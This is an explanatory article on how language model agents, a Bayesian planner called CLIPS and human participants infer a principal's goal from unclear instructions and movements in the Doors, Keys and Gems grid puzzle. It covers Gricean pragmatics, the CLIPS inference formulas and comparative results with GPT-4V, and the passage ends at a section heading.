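# Can language model agents infer a human partner's unclear instructions as well as people do? Evidence from shared grid tasks

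## What must the assistant work out, and what makes an instruction unclear?

People often ask for help in words that do not fully specify what the helper should do. In linguistics, the study of how listeners fill such gaps is called pragmatics, and artificial intelligence researchers have tried to build programs that fill them too. Much of that research uses a small puzzle in which two players share a grid. One player, the principal, has a goal and gives an instruction. The other, the assistant, interprets the instruction and helps. A language model, another program or a human volunteer can play the assistant, so researchers can compare them on the same problems. The assistant's central task is goal inference, which means working out the principal's goal from the instruction, the principal's movements and the surroundings.

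### A request for one key

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) compares language models with 52 people and uses the map below as a worked example. P is the principal and A is the assistant. Lowercase r and y are red and yellow keys, capital R and Y are doors, g is a gem and # is a wall.

```
r . . . A # # g
y . # # . # # .
# # # # . # # .
. R . . . . P .
. # . # # # # .
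. # . # # # # Y
Y # . # # # # .
g # g # # # # g
```

The principal walks four cells to the left, stops beside the red door and asks, "Can you pass me the red key?" There is only one red key, so it is clear which key the principal means, but the assistant must still work out what it is for. The gems at the top right and bottom centre can be reached without a key, and the gem at the bottom right is behind a yellow door. Only the gem at the bottom left is behind a red door, and the walk to the left also fits that gem. Between the red door and that gem is a yellow door, which the principal has not mentioned.

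A useful assistant therefore brings both keys. The yellow key lies directly below the red one. Counting steps on the map, collecting it on the same trip adds two steps, while coming back for it later from where the principal stands would take eighteen. An assistant that brings only the red key does what the principal asked but leaves the principal stuck a few cells further on. Researchers call such an assistant a literal listener because it follows the words of the instruction without considering the goal.

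### The rules of the puzzle

The puzzle is Doors, Keys and Gems. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, used a version for one player, in which an observer tries to tell from the player's moves which gem the player is after. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, turned it into a game for two and let the principal speak. Details vary a little between studies, but the main rules are these:

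- The principal wants one particular gem, usually out of four. The principal knows which, and the assistant does not.
- A key opens only doors of its own colour, and it disappears after opening one door.
- The assistant may not pick up gems. It can help by fetching keys and handing them over from a neighbouring cell, or by opening doors itself.
- Moves cost something, so a good assistant gets the principal to the gem cheaply. In the 2023 version waiting costs 60% as much as any other action.

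Each key works only once, so two red doors need two red keys, and the assistant has to count the doors on the principal's route as well as notice their colours. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), a study of players who plan badly, includes games in which a player uses every key within reach and permanently loses access to the gem they want. The map above allows the same mistake, since it has two yellow doors and only one yellow key.

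The assistant must work out which gem the principal wants, how the principal plans to reach it, and which part of the work to do itself. It can get some of these right without the others. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, include a problem in which the principal asks for a yellow key while going to pick up a red one. Three gems remain plausible, but the same yellow key is the sensible one to fetch whichever one is the goal, so the assistant can help well without knowing the goal. An assistant can also identify the right gem but go to fetch a badly placed key.

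### Why people say so little

The usual view in linguistics is that leaving things out is normal and mostly efficient, so the principal in the first scene did nothing unusual by not saying "the red key and the yellow key". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build this view into their account of the speaker. The principal has a plan for both players in mind but mentions only a few salient steps, because long sentences take effort. In their everyday example, someone says "Can you hold that door?" The sentence doesn't specify which door, but the listener can see which one the speaker is walking towards.

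The standard theory of why this works comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. His cooperative principle holds that conversation depends on speakers and listeners cooperating. Under its four maxims, a speaker should give as much information as the listener needs (Quantity), be truthful (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner). When a remark seems to break a maxim, a listener who still assumes cooperation looks for an unstated meaning that would make sense of it, which Grice called an implicature. "The red key" is too little information for someone who must pass two doors, so an assistant that assumes the principal is cooperative will look for the rest.

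Requests also tend to be indirect. Literally, "Can you pass me the red key?" is a question about ability. The philosopher John Searle called such requests indirect speech acts, where the listener has to infer what the speaker wants done from what the sentence literally means. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* that "I'm cold" can be a request to close the window. They had 36 people assemble, sort and polish objects with a robot that experimenters controlled remotely. Judging from interviews, participants seem to have made indirect requests largely without deliberate thought, relying on earlier commands, gestures and where things lay on the table. Psychologists call such shared knowledge common ground. In the grid, it consists of the rules, the map and whatever the principal has just done in full view.

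### Four ways for an instruction to go wrong

*Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) sorts unclear instructions into kinds, each of which breaks one of the four maxims.

| Maxim broken | Kind of instruction | Example in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Incomplete: leaves out something the assistant needs | The principal needs two blue keys and mentions one |
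| Quality | Invalid: asks for something impossible | The principal asks for a blue key and the grid has none |
| Relation | Irrelevant: has nothing to do with the task | "Can you dance?" |
| Manner | Ambiguous: has two or more plausible readings | "Unlock a red door", with two identical red doors |

Which label an instruction gets depends on the situation as well as the wording. In *Gricean Norms*, Saad and colleagues count "Can you get the red key?" as clear on a map where a single red key is all the principal needs. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, the same words are incomplete on the map above. An assistant therefore needs at least a guess at the principal's goal before it can tell whether anything is missing from an instruction. It is also debatable whether the principal on the map above breaks a maxim at all. If both players can see the yellow door, "the red key" may be all a cooperative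 speaker needs to say.

Pointing words such as "this", "that" and "there" are also hard to interpret, because the listener has to connect them to a place and the principal can't point in the grid. The assistant has to rely on the principal's movement instead. When the principal heads for a red door and says "Can you go and unlock that door?", the movement shows which door they mean. Distance alone doesn't always identify the door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues include a case where two doors are equally close to a principal who says "this", but only one makes sense as part of a route to a gem. An instruction can also leave something out even when its pointing word is clear. In one scenario from *Theory of Mind in Action*, the principal stands by a red door and says "Give me a red key for this door?" The door is easy to identify, but the principal really needs two keys because there is a second red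 door further along the route.

Most of the grid studies concentrate on incomplete and ambiguous instructions. Saad and colleagues excluded invalid and irrelevant instructions from *Theory of Mind in Action*, arguing that they are less typical of cooperation and would shift the task towards detecting deception, sarcasm or a breakdown in conversation. That seems right for irrelevant instructions such as "Can you dance?", but it is less convincing for invalid ones, since a cooperative person who misreads the map can ask for a blue key that does not exist.

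### How much mind-reading does this take?

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use those attributions in reasoning. First-order reasoning is about what someone else thinks or wants, as in "I believe that you want the red key." Second-order reasoning is about what someone thinks about another person's thoughts, as in "I believe that you believe that I know which key is needed." Saad and colleagues argue that cooperative tasks like theirs mostly call for first-order reasoning, and that bargaining, persuasion and deceit call for second-order reasoning.

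To bring the right keys in the red-key scene, the assistant needs to attribute a goal to the principal and find a route to that goal. One could also describe the scene in second-order terms, saying that the principal leaves out the yellow key because they expect the assistant to see the yellow door, but the assistant can bring the right keys without representing that expectation.

The assistant also doesn't need to track a belief that differs from its own. Psychologists' best-known tests of theory of mind involve false beliefs, where someone looks for an object in the place it used to be. In the standard two-player game, both players see the whole map, so the principal has no false beliefs about where things are. Success in this game is therefore evidence about inferring goals, but it provides little evidence about inferring beliefs. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*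 (2024) describes a single-player variant that involves both. Its 18 scenarios contain closed boxes, each empty or holding one key, and observers have to judge what the player thinks is inside as well as which gem the player wants.

### What a language model gets to work with

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives. It becomes an agent when other software describes a situation to it and treats its output as a choice of action. The description can be minimal. For example, the prompt in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a key-and-door maze in symbols, much like the map above, gives the positions of the agent and the goal, and includes an instruction to decide the next move. In the shared puzzle, the model has to work out the goal first, and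 researchers typically ask it for a whole plan instead of a single step.

Two prompting techniques recur in these studies. Few-shot prompting puts a few solved problems before the new one, so that the model can follow their pattern without further training. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, often by including such reasoning in the solved problems. For *Gricean Norms*, Saad and colleagues gave 14 such examples to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. In one, the principal asks for a green key that does not exist, and the sample answer is to offer the yellow key, the red key or both.

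Worked examples in the prompt make the results harder to interpret. If the prompt explains the red-key scene, the model has already been shown that a request for one key can call for two. To do well on a new map, it must still apply that lesson to a different layout, but it doesn't have to discover that principals leave things out of their instructions.

### Why researchers use grids, and what grids leave out

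In a grid with known rules, a search program can compute the plan that takes the least effort to reach each gem. Researchers can then check an assistant's choice against that plan, which they can seldom do with everyday requests. The correct choice still depends on assumptions about effort. A principal might value the assistant's effort less than their own and ask for help that looks wasteful if every step counts the same. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed for this by including four ways of weighting the two players' actions in their program.

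Grids also let researchers control the evidence. They can keep the layout fixed, change the wording or the principal's direction, and see whether the assistant's guess changes. People can take the same test as programs because a script controls the principal, so each problem presents the same moves followed by the same request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed 100 participants 15 problems each and had them tick the likely gems and the keys or doors the assistant should deal with.

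Misunderstandings in these grid tasks are simpler than those in ordinary life. There are four possible goals, whereas a person in a kitchen might have hundreds. The principal usually speaks once and cannot then correct the assistant. Saad and colleagues acknowledge that *Gricean Norms* leaves out emotion, nonverbal cues, humour and sarcasm, and that real users differ in what they mean by similar words. Some of the gap between these tasks and ordinary life is easy to close. In a simulated household that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also used, with 6 to 12 possible goals per scenario, the principal sets out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that this means three of each. The reasoning is much the same as with the two keys.

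Grid tasks also require spatial reasoning, which has little to do with understanding people. An assistant must see that a wall blocks one key, or that a door lies on the way to a gem. *Gricean Norms* reports that GPT-4 sometimes misread such relations even when given a map drawn in symbols and a written list of every object's position. An assistant can therefore choose the wrong key because it misread the map, even if it understood what the principal meant.

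## How can a goal be inferred from movements and words together?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the inference from movements and words as a calculation in cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), a program that plays the assistant in Doors, Keys and Gems. For each gem, CLIPS models how a principal who wanted it would move and speak. The better this fits what the principal did and said, the higher the probability CLIPS gives that gem. It then picks the action that should get the principal to their gem with the least effort, given the gems that are still plausible.

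### Inferring a goal from movements

Planning produces actions from a goal, while inverse planning infers the goal by considering which one would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through simple mazes with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway so they could rate how likely each goal was. In some mazes, the wall in the dot's way had a gap. When the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, participants took the unused route into account and thought the dot was less likely to be heading for a goal that the gap led to directly.

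Baker and colleagues describe this reasoning with Bayes' rule. For a known maze, it comes to:

```
P(goal | actions)  ∝  P(actions | goal) × P(goal)
```

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of these actions for someone with that goal. Multiplying the two for every goal and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives P(goal | actions), the posterior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and is used because the formula leaves out the rescaling.

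The likelihood is the difficult part because people do not always take the shortest path. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She might be moving erratically, have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand. They built a model for each explanation, and the one that allowed for changes of mind fitted people's judgements best in the first experiment. CLIPS, by contrast, assumes that the principal wants the same gem throughout, so it has to treat a change of direction as noise. That assumption is reasonable in a puzzle that lasts a few dozen moves, but less so for someone cooking dinner.

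### A principal who plans for both players

CLIPS starts with a prior that each of the four gems is equally likely to be the goal. For each gem, it then computes a joint plan for the principal and the assistant. It models the principal as following their own part of the plan and expecting the assistant to follow the other part.

A more realistic principal would realise that the assistant does not know the goal yet, but then the assistant would have to reason about what the principal thinks the assistant believes, and so on. Treating the two as planning together avoids this regress, and psychologists who study joint intentionality argue that people often cooperate in a similar way. The assumption is slightly odd because, as *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* acknowledges, a principal whose partner already shared the plan would have no reason to say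 it aloud. The paper defends it as an approximation that keeps the calculation manageable.

The program also needs a cost for each action. In the grid, most actions cost 1, but picking up an item costs the principal 5 and the assistant only 1, so the best plan tends to send the assistant for the keys. In CLIPS's four sets of costs, the principal's other actions cost either 1 or 2, and unlocking a door costs the assistant either 1 or 5. All four sets start out equally likely.

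The principal in the model usually takes good actions but sometimes takes worse ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues represent this with a Boltzmann policy, a rule that makes an action less probable the more it costs:

```
π(a | s)  =  exp(−β × Q(s, a))  /  Σ exp(−β × Q(s, a′))
```

- π(a | s) is the probability of the joint action a when the grid is in state s. The players take turns, so in practice a joint action is one player's move while the other waits.
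- Q(s, a) is the estimated cost of reaching the gem if the players begin with a.
- The sum runs over every action a′ that is possible in that state.
- β, the rationality parameter, controls how strongly the principal prefers cheap actions. At zero they would move at random, and at very high values they would almost never make a mistake.

In an invented example, a principal can step only left or right, and the gem is 10 steps away if they go left first and 12 if they go right first. The formula gives a step to the left a probability of 88% when β is 1 and 56% when β is 1/8.

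The value of β also determines how much an assistant can learn from watching. Suppose there is a second gem in the opposite direction and the principal takes four steps to the left. If β is 1, those steps favour the left-hand gem by about 3,000 to 1. If β is 1/8, they favour it by less than 3 to 1, because a careless principal might easily have wandered that way. Since the assistant doesn't know how careful the principal is, CLIPS averages over 33 values of β between 1/8 and 32, weighting each by how well it fits the principal's moves.

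Estimating Q means solving the puzzle repeatedly, because each gem needs its own plan and the best plan changes as the players move. CLIPS searches ahead from the current position, through up to about 260,000 states per search, and reuses its earlier results.

### From a plan to a sentence

The model principal then has to put part of the plan into words. CLIPS represents this in three steps.

1. It takes the planned actions and keeps only the salient ones, meaning those a person would be likely to mention. In the grid these are picking up, handing over and unlocking. Ordinary steps are left out.
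2. It picks a random handful of the salient actions, three at most, and combines them into a command. The command is written in a formal notation and usually describes objects by kind, as in "hand over a key that is red".
3. A language model estimates how likely a person would be to express that command in the words the principal used.

CLIPS uses the language model only to calculate how probable the principal's sentence is as a translation of a given command. The prompt contains 18 commands paired with ordinary sentences, followed by the new command. It leaves out the map and the principal's movements, and the model doesn't choose the assistant's actions. For the grid puzzles, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used curie, an OpenAI base model with 6.7 billion parameters. A base model hasn't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. That training can make a model put nearly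 all its probability on one phrasing, which is unhelpful for comparing many. OpenAI had withdrawn curie by January 2024, so nobody can reproduce the grid results exactly, though the researchers expected a replacement model to give similar ones.

The random choice in step 2 allows CLIPS to handle incomplete instructions. On the map in the previous section, the principal asks for the red key but also needs the yellow one. In a simplified version, the plan for the bottom-left gem has two salient actions, handing over the red key and handing over the yellow key, and the principal could mention either key or both. If these three options are equally likely, a request for the red key alone comes up a third of the time, so it fits the two-key plan fairly well. The request fits very badly with a plan that needs only a yellow key, because no command in that plan mentions a red one.

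The same calculation also gives some weight to what the principal leaves out. If another gem needed only the red key, a plan to reach it would always produce that request, so the request would favour that gem by three to one, roughly in line with Grice's maxim of Quantity. No gem on this map needs only a red key, so the omission doesn't mislead the assistant.

### Combining the evidence

CLIPS multiplies the likelihoods of the movements and the words together. Leaving out terms that are the same for every gem, the update is:

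```
P(g, π | evidence)  ∝  P(g, π) × Π P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(aₜ | sₜ, π)

where  P(uₜ | sₜ, π)  =  Σ P(uₜ | c) × P(c | sₜ, π)
```

- g is a possible goal, here one of the gems, and π is a joint plan for reaching it.
- P(g, π) is the prior for that goal and plan.
- t numbers the turns so far, and Π means multiplying the terms that follow it across all of them.
- sₜ is the state of the grid at turn t.
- aₜ is the principal's action on that turn, and P(aₜ | sₜ, π) is its probability under the Boltzmann policy.
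- uₜ is what the principal says. On silent turns CLIPS leaves this factor out.
- c is a command. P(c | sₜ, π) is the chance that the principal would pick that command from the plan, and P(uₜ | c) is the language model's score for the sentence given the command. The sum Σ runs over all the commands.

Adding up the probabilities of all the plans for a gem gives the probability of the gem itself.

CLIPS links the words and the movements only through the plan. If the principal walks towards a door and asks for "that door" to be unlocked, the sentence fits any plan in which the assistant opens a door, and the walk raises the probability of plans that use the door the principal is approaching. CLIPS therefore doesn't need to work out what "that" refers to before inferring the goal. But it cannot model a principal who says "that door" because they know their walk has already shown which door they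 mean.

### Why the assistant should ignore its own moves

The formula uses the principal's actions as evidence but not the assistant's, even though the joint plan covers both players. An outside observer would be right to use both players' actions. The model in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents* does so because its observer is watching two other players.

An assistant that treated its own actions as evidence of the principal's goal could easily mislead itself. Suppose it hasn't moved yet. If the principal wanted a gem behind a locked door, the joint plan would probably have the assistant on its way to a key by now, so standing still would count as evidence against that gem. The assistant would conclude that the principal wants a gem they can reach alone, and would keep standing still. To use invented numbers, suppose the principal has done nothing, and the assistant waits on 10%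 of turns under the plan for the locked gem and 90% under the plan for the reachable one. Three idle turns by the assistant would then favour the reachable gem by 729 to 1.

The mistake is to treat the assistant's inaction as a result of the principal's goal, when the assistant stood still because it did not know the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid this error with the do-operator, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The expression do(x) means that somebody set x from outside, so its value is not evidence of what would normally cause it. CLIPS treats the assistant's past actions this way. Those actions still change the grid, since a key that the assistant has picked up is no longer on the floor, and CLIPS takes these changes into account when evaluating the principal's next move. The group's 2023 paper had suggested that an assistant could infer the shared goal from both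 partners' actions, which could lead to this error, and the later formula corrects it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the principal acts, each of three gems is equally likely to be the goal. The principal makes a few moves and then asks for a key, and the assistant can fetch key 1 or key 2.

| | Gem 1 | Gem 2 | Gem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the movements | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
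| Likelihood of the words | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Posterior | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Total steps if the assistant fetches key 1 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| Total steps if the assistant fetches key 2 | 13 | 12 | 12 |

The products add up to 0.182, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors. The words nearly rule out gem 3 but fit gems 1 and 2 equally well, so only the movements distinguish those two, favoring one over the other by two to one.

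It would be natural to settle on gem 1 and fetch key 1. CLIPS instead compares the expected cost of each action, which is its cost under each gem weighted by the probability of that gem:

```
key 1:  0.66 × 10  +  0.33 × 20  +  0.01 × 12  ≈  13.3
key 2:  0.66 × 13  +  0.33 × 12  +  0.01 × 12  ≈  12.7
```

The assistant fetches key 2, even though gem 1 is twice as likely as gem 2, because choosing key 2 wastes only three steps if the principal wants gem 1, while choosing key 1 wastes eight if they want gem 2. Key 1 becomes the better choice only when gem 1 is more than 8/3 times as likely as gem 2, and one more move toward gem 1 might be enough to make it so. Gem 3 doesn't affect the decision because both keys take the same number of steps if the principal wants it. CLIPS would ignore gem 3 at this stage anyway, since it drops possibilities with a probability below 2% when choosing an action.

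In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, the principal asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. Door 2 is on the most efficient route to the blue gem, which is the most likely goal, but door 3 leads to both the blue gem and the green one. CLIPS opens door 3. The researchers compared it with an assistant that picks one gem at random, weighted by how likely each gem is to be the goal, and then follows the best plan for reaching it. That assistant opened door 2 about 66% of the time, which would leave the principal stuck if they wanted the green gem.

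CLIPS treats the instruction only as evidence of what the principal wants, and its action rule doesn't require the assistant to follow it. CLIPS can therefore bring two keys when the principal asked for one, but a wrong inference can also lead it to do something the principal neither asked for nor needed. This happened in one of the 30 grid puzzles, where the principal's inefficient moves suggested the wrong gem and CLIPS helped with that gem. The assistant that picked gems at random did slightly better there because it sometimes picked the right gem.

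### Assistance games and rational speech acts

CLIPS draws on two older lines of research. One studies assistance games, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines as games where a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot therefore has a reason to learn what the human wants. The human also has a reason to make this easy, which *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes as an incentive to behave informatively. In the grid, for example, a principal might take a slightly longer route because it shows more clearly which gem they want.

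In a full solution to an assistance game, each player's strategy accounts for the other's. This is usually too hard to compute, and it may assume people think more strategically than they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix the principal's behaviour in advance, which leaves only the assistant's choices to work out. As a result, CLIPS doesn't recognise deliberate signals. It would treat the longer route as a slightly careless choice and probably learn less from it than the principal intended.

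The assistant's model of the principal matters even when the principal isn't sending signals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from an action depends on the human's entire policy, including what they would have done if they had a different goal. A step to the left is little evidence of the goal if the principal would have gone left whichever gem they wanted. An assistant with the wrong model can therefore observe every move correctly and still infer the wrong goal.

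The other line of research is rational speech act theory, which applies similar reasoning to language. A speaker weighs how informative a sentence would be against the effort of saying it, and a listener infers what such a speaker probably meant. In fuller versions, the speaker also anticipates how the listener will interpret each option. CLIPS uses a simpler speaker who mentions a few relevant actions, chosen at random. With three red keys on the map, a careful speaker might realise that "the red key" is unclear and add "the one next to you". The speaker in CLIPS does not check for this, so the assistant can't infer anything from the principal's judgement that "the red key" was clear enough.

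### What the method cannot do

CLIPS closely matched people's judgements in the grid, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had set up much of the model by hand. They chose the costs, decided which actions were salient and wrote the example sentences. They also kept the list of commands short by excluding some kinds, such as those that mention only the principal's own actions. If the principal said "I'm going for the blue gem", no command on the list would match, even though the sentence would be very helpful. The researchers suggest that a program could learn some of these settings, such as which actions people tend to mention, from data.

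CLIPS also has to check every goal and every command, which is only practical when there are few of them. With 10 salient actions there are 175 ways to choose up to three, and with 20 there are 1,350. The number of goals can grow just as quickly. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Tan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) studied a game in which people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word being spelled. With 9 to 11 blocks, there can be 150 to 800 possible words.

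Tan and colleagues' program guesses words that would complete what is already on the table, then uses inverse planning to discard those that no longer make sense. If the stack reads "ink", "pink" is an obvious guess, but it becomes unlikely once the player puts a t on top of the p. The program's guesses overlapped with those of 100 people by 0.33 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for a program that considered every word. The difference is small, but Tan and colleagues' program reached similar accuracy with far less computation. It works only from actions and cannot use instructions.

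*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses both movements and words to infer goals without a fixed list. In its cooking tasks, a person might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and put water on to boil. A language model suggests dishes that would fit and revises the list as the person continues. This covers far more goals than CLIPS could, but it relies on the language model's judgement of how well a dish fits instead of calculating what someone making that dish would do. That makes it harder to tell why the robot favours one dish over another. The robot can also ask a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

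CLIPS cannot ask questions, and its action rule would give it no reason to. When it evaluates an action, it assumes that both players will then follow the best plan for the gem the principal wants, as if the assistant were about to find out which gem that is. Under this assumption, spending steps to gain information is never worthwhile. CLIPS can update its probabilities as the principal moves, but it never chooses an action in order to learn something. In the worked example, an assistant that knew the goal would fetch key 1 for gem 1 and key 2 otherwise, taking about 10.7 steps on average instead of 12.7. Asking "Which gem do you want?" would therefore be worthwhile if the answer was reliable and asking took less than two steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest having the assistant take its possible future beliefs into account when it plans, so that it can weigh the value of an answer against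 the effort of asking.

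## How did people, a Bayesian planner and GPT-4V compare on the same puzzles?

In 2024, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS, 100 people and GPT-4V (a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images) on the same 30 Doors, Keys and Gems puzzles. CLIPS chose the right help more often than the average participant. GPT-4V identified the principal's gem about as often as random guessing would. Newer models do far better on similar puzzles, so GPT-4V's score is now mostly of historical interest, but the human results and the comparisons with simpler programs are still useful.

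### What the participants did

The researchers recruited participants in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant completed a tutorial, answered five comprehension questions and then saw 15 puzzles in random order. Each puzzle received about 50 sets of answers. An animation showed the principal's moves, and the instruction appeared at the end. Participants ticked all the likely gems and then the keys or doors that would help, but they didn't have to plan or play the rest of the game.

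The team based the puzzles on how people had communicated in exploratory studies. Some instructions were ambiguous and others incomplete. Some also mentioned what the principal was about to do, as in "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" The principal's moves and words together revealed the goal in some puzzles but left several gems plausible in others. The principal spoke only once per puzzle because a second instruction would have made the goal too obvious.

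Participants received $4 plus a small bonus. Someone who ticked N gems earned 1/N of a point if the true goal was among them, and choosing exactly the right help earned another point. A perfect score of 30 points was worth one dollar. The researchers wanted the bonus to encourage people to show how sure they were, but it favours ticking a single gem, even though the question asked for all the likely ones. If you think one gem is 60% likely and another 40%, ticking only the first earns 0.6 points on average, while ticking both earns 0.5. With so little money at stake, this may not have changed many answers.

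### How well did each of them do?

The first measure is the probability an assistant assigns to the gem the principal wants. Guessing at random among four gems would score 0.25. Even a perfect reasoner would average less than 1.0, because some puzzles don't contain enough information to identify the goal. In a hypothetical set where half the puzzles identified the goal and the other half left two gems equally likely, a perfect reasoner would average 0.75.

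The other two measures assess the assistant's help. Precision is the share of the keys or doors the assistant chose that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that it chose. If the principal needs a red key and a yellow key, an assistant that brings only the red one has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.5.

The researchers also tested two reduced versions of CLIPS, one using only the principal's words and the other only their movements. Two literal listeners, described below, made no guess about the goal.

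| Assistant | Probability on the true gem | Precision of help | Recall of help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, movements only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Literal listener, cheapest match | – | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Literal listener, random match | – | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The conference version by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-4V a recall of 0.26.

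CLIPS's lead over people in identifying the gem is small, given standard errors of 0.05 for CLIPS and 0.04 for people. Its lead in choosing help is much clearer, but the same team designed CLIPS, wrote the puzzles and decided which help counted as right. The team counted only the most efficient help consistent with the instruction, so a participant who chose a slightly longer way that still worked would have lost points. The scripted principal also behaves much like the one CLIPS models.

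The words-only version, which ignored the principal's moves, chose help about as well as the average participant. The map and the rules were apparently enough to make sense of many of the instructions. Adding the moves raised the probability assigned to the true gem from 0.55 to 0.74 and the recall of help from 0.83 to 0.97.

The movements-only version did badly largely because it had to stop updating its guesses early. To match what the participants saw, the researchers stopped all the programs from updating once the principal had spoken. When the programs could keep updating while they helped, the movements-only version reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.90, and full CLIPS reached 1.00 on both. Movements can therefore reveal a lot about the goal, but an instruction lets the assistant start helping sooner. Even with continued updating, the movements-only version's plans were about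 15% longer than those of standard CLIPS.

The researchers also tested CLIPS on 25 problems in VirtualHome, the simulated household, but did not test people or GPT-4V there. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 using words only and 0.25 using movements only. Its help had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, compared with 0.64 and 0.70 for a literal listener.

### How closely did the programs match people's judgements?

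An assistant can score well while reasoning quite differently from people, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured the Pearson correlation between each program's answers and the participants' average answers. This correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Assistant | Correlation on goals | Correlation on help |
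|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| CLIPS, words only | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CLIPS, movements only | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Literal listener, cheapest match | – | 0.47 |
| Literal listener, random match | – | 0.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Individual participants also differed from the average. For goals, their median correlation with the average was 0.85, and the middle half of participants ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. For help, the median was 0.87 and the middle half ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. Most people therefore interpreted the puzzles in broadly the same way, but a sizeable minority gave rather different answers.

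CLIPS was closer to the average human answer than the typical participant was, but this doesn't mean it reasoned more like a human than the participants did. A participant can only tick a box or leave it empty, whereas CLIPS gives a probability, which can match the average of 50 people's ticks much more closely. Averaging also removes many individual mistakes. If 80% of people tick the right key and the rest are spread over several wrong ones, the right key still has by far the highest average. This helps explain how CLIPS could agree so well with people as a group while scoring higher than they did individually.

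### Six kinds of unclear instruction

Each literal listener lists the commands the assistant could carry out and uses a language model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, to score how well each command fits the principal's sentence. Neither listener takes the gems or the principal's movements into account. When several objects fit a command, one listener chooses among them at random and the other carries out the command in the most efficient way.

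Zhi-Xuan and colleagues illustrate their results with six puzzles. The last column follows from how the literal listeners work.

| Kind of problem | What happens | What CLIPS does | Where a literal listener goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous description | The principal asks for a red key and there are three | Fetches key 2, which helps the principal reach the yellow gem | Any of the three satisfies the request, so it may bring one that is no use |
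| Ambiguous "this" | Two doors are equally close to a principal who says "this" door | Picks door 3, which fits a route to a likely gem | It has no route in mind, so it may open door 2 |
| Partial instruction | The principal asks for one red key but needs two | Fetches keys 4 and 5 | It brings one key and considers the job finished |
| Uncertain goal | The principal asks for a yellow key while going to pick up a red one | Fetches key 3, on the left, where the three plausible gems are | It ignores where the principal is going, so it may choose a yellow key in the wrong place |
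| Joint instruction | The principal mentions getting a red key and asks for a blue door to be unlocked | Unlocks door 4 so that the principal can go on to unlock door 5 | It doesn't use the principal's half of the plan to decide which blue door matters |
| Safe assistance | The principal asks for a red door to be unlocked and there are two | Unlocks door 3, which leads to both the blue and green gems | Either door will do, so it may open door 2 and cut off the green gem |

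The literal listener brings too little only when given the partial instruction. In the other five cases, it can do exactly what the principal asked and still choose the wrong object. Choosing the match that is easiest to fetch is not much safer than choosing one at random, because that key may be useless for the gem the principal wants.

Participants generally coped well with the uncertain goal and safe assistance puzzles, even though neither puzzle settles which gem the principal wants.

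Across all 30 puzzles, the literal listeners' plans were about 55% longer than CLIPS's. Part of that difference comes from the test's design, because the principal had to finish the game alone once a literal listener had carried out the instruction, while CLIPS could keep helping. On the other hand, the researchers made joint instructions easier for the literal listeners by removing the part about the principal's own action, so "I'm getting the red key, can you get the blue key?" became "Can you get the blue key?"

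### Why did GPT-4V do so badly?

GPT-4V received the same rules as the participants, a picture of the grid and the principal's instruction. It had to identify the gem most likely to be the goal and the keys or doors the assistant should deal with. It wrote a short explanation before each answer.

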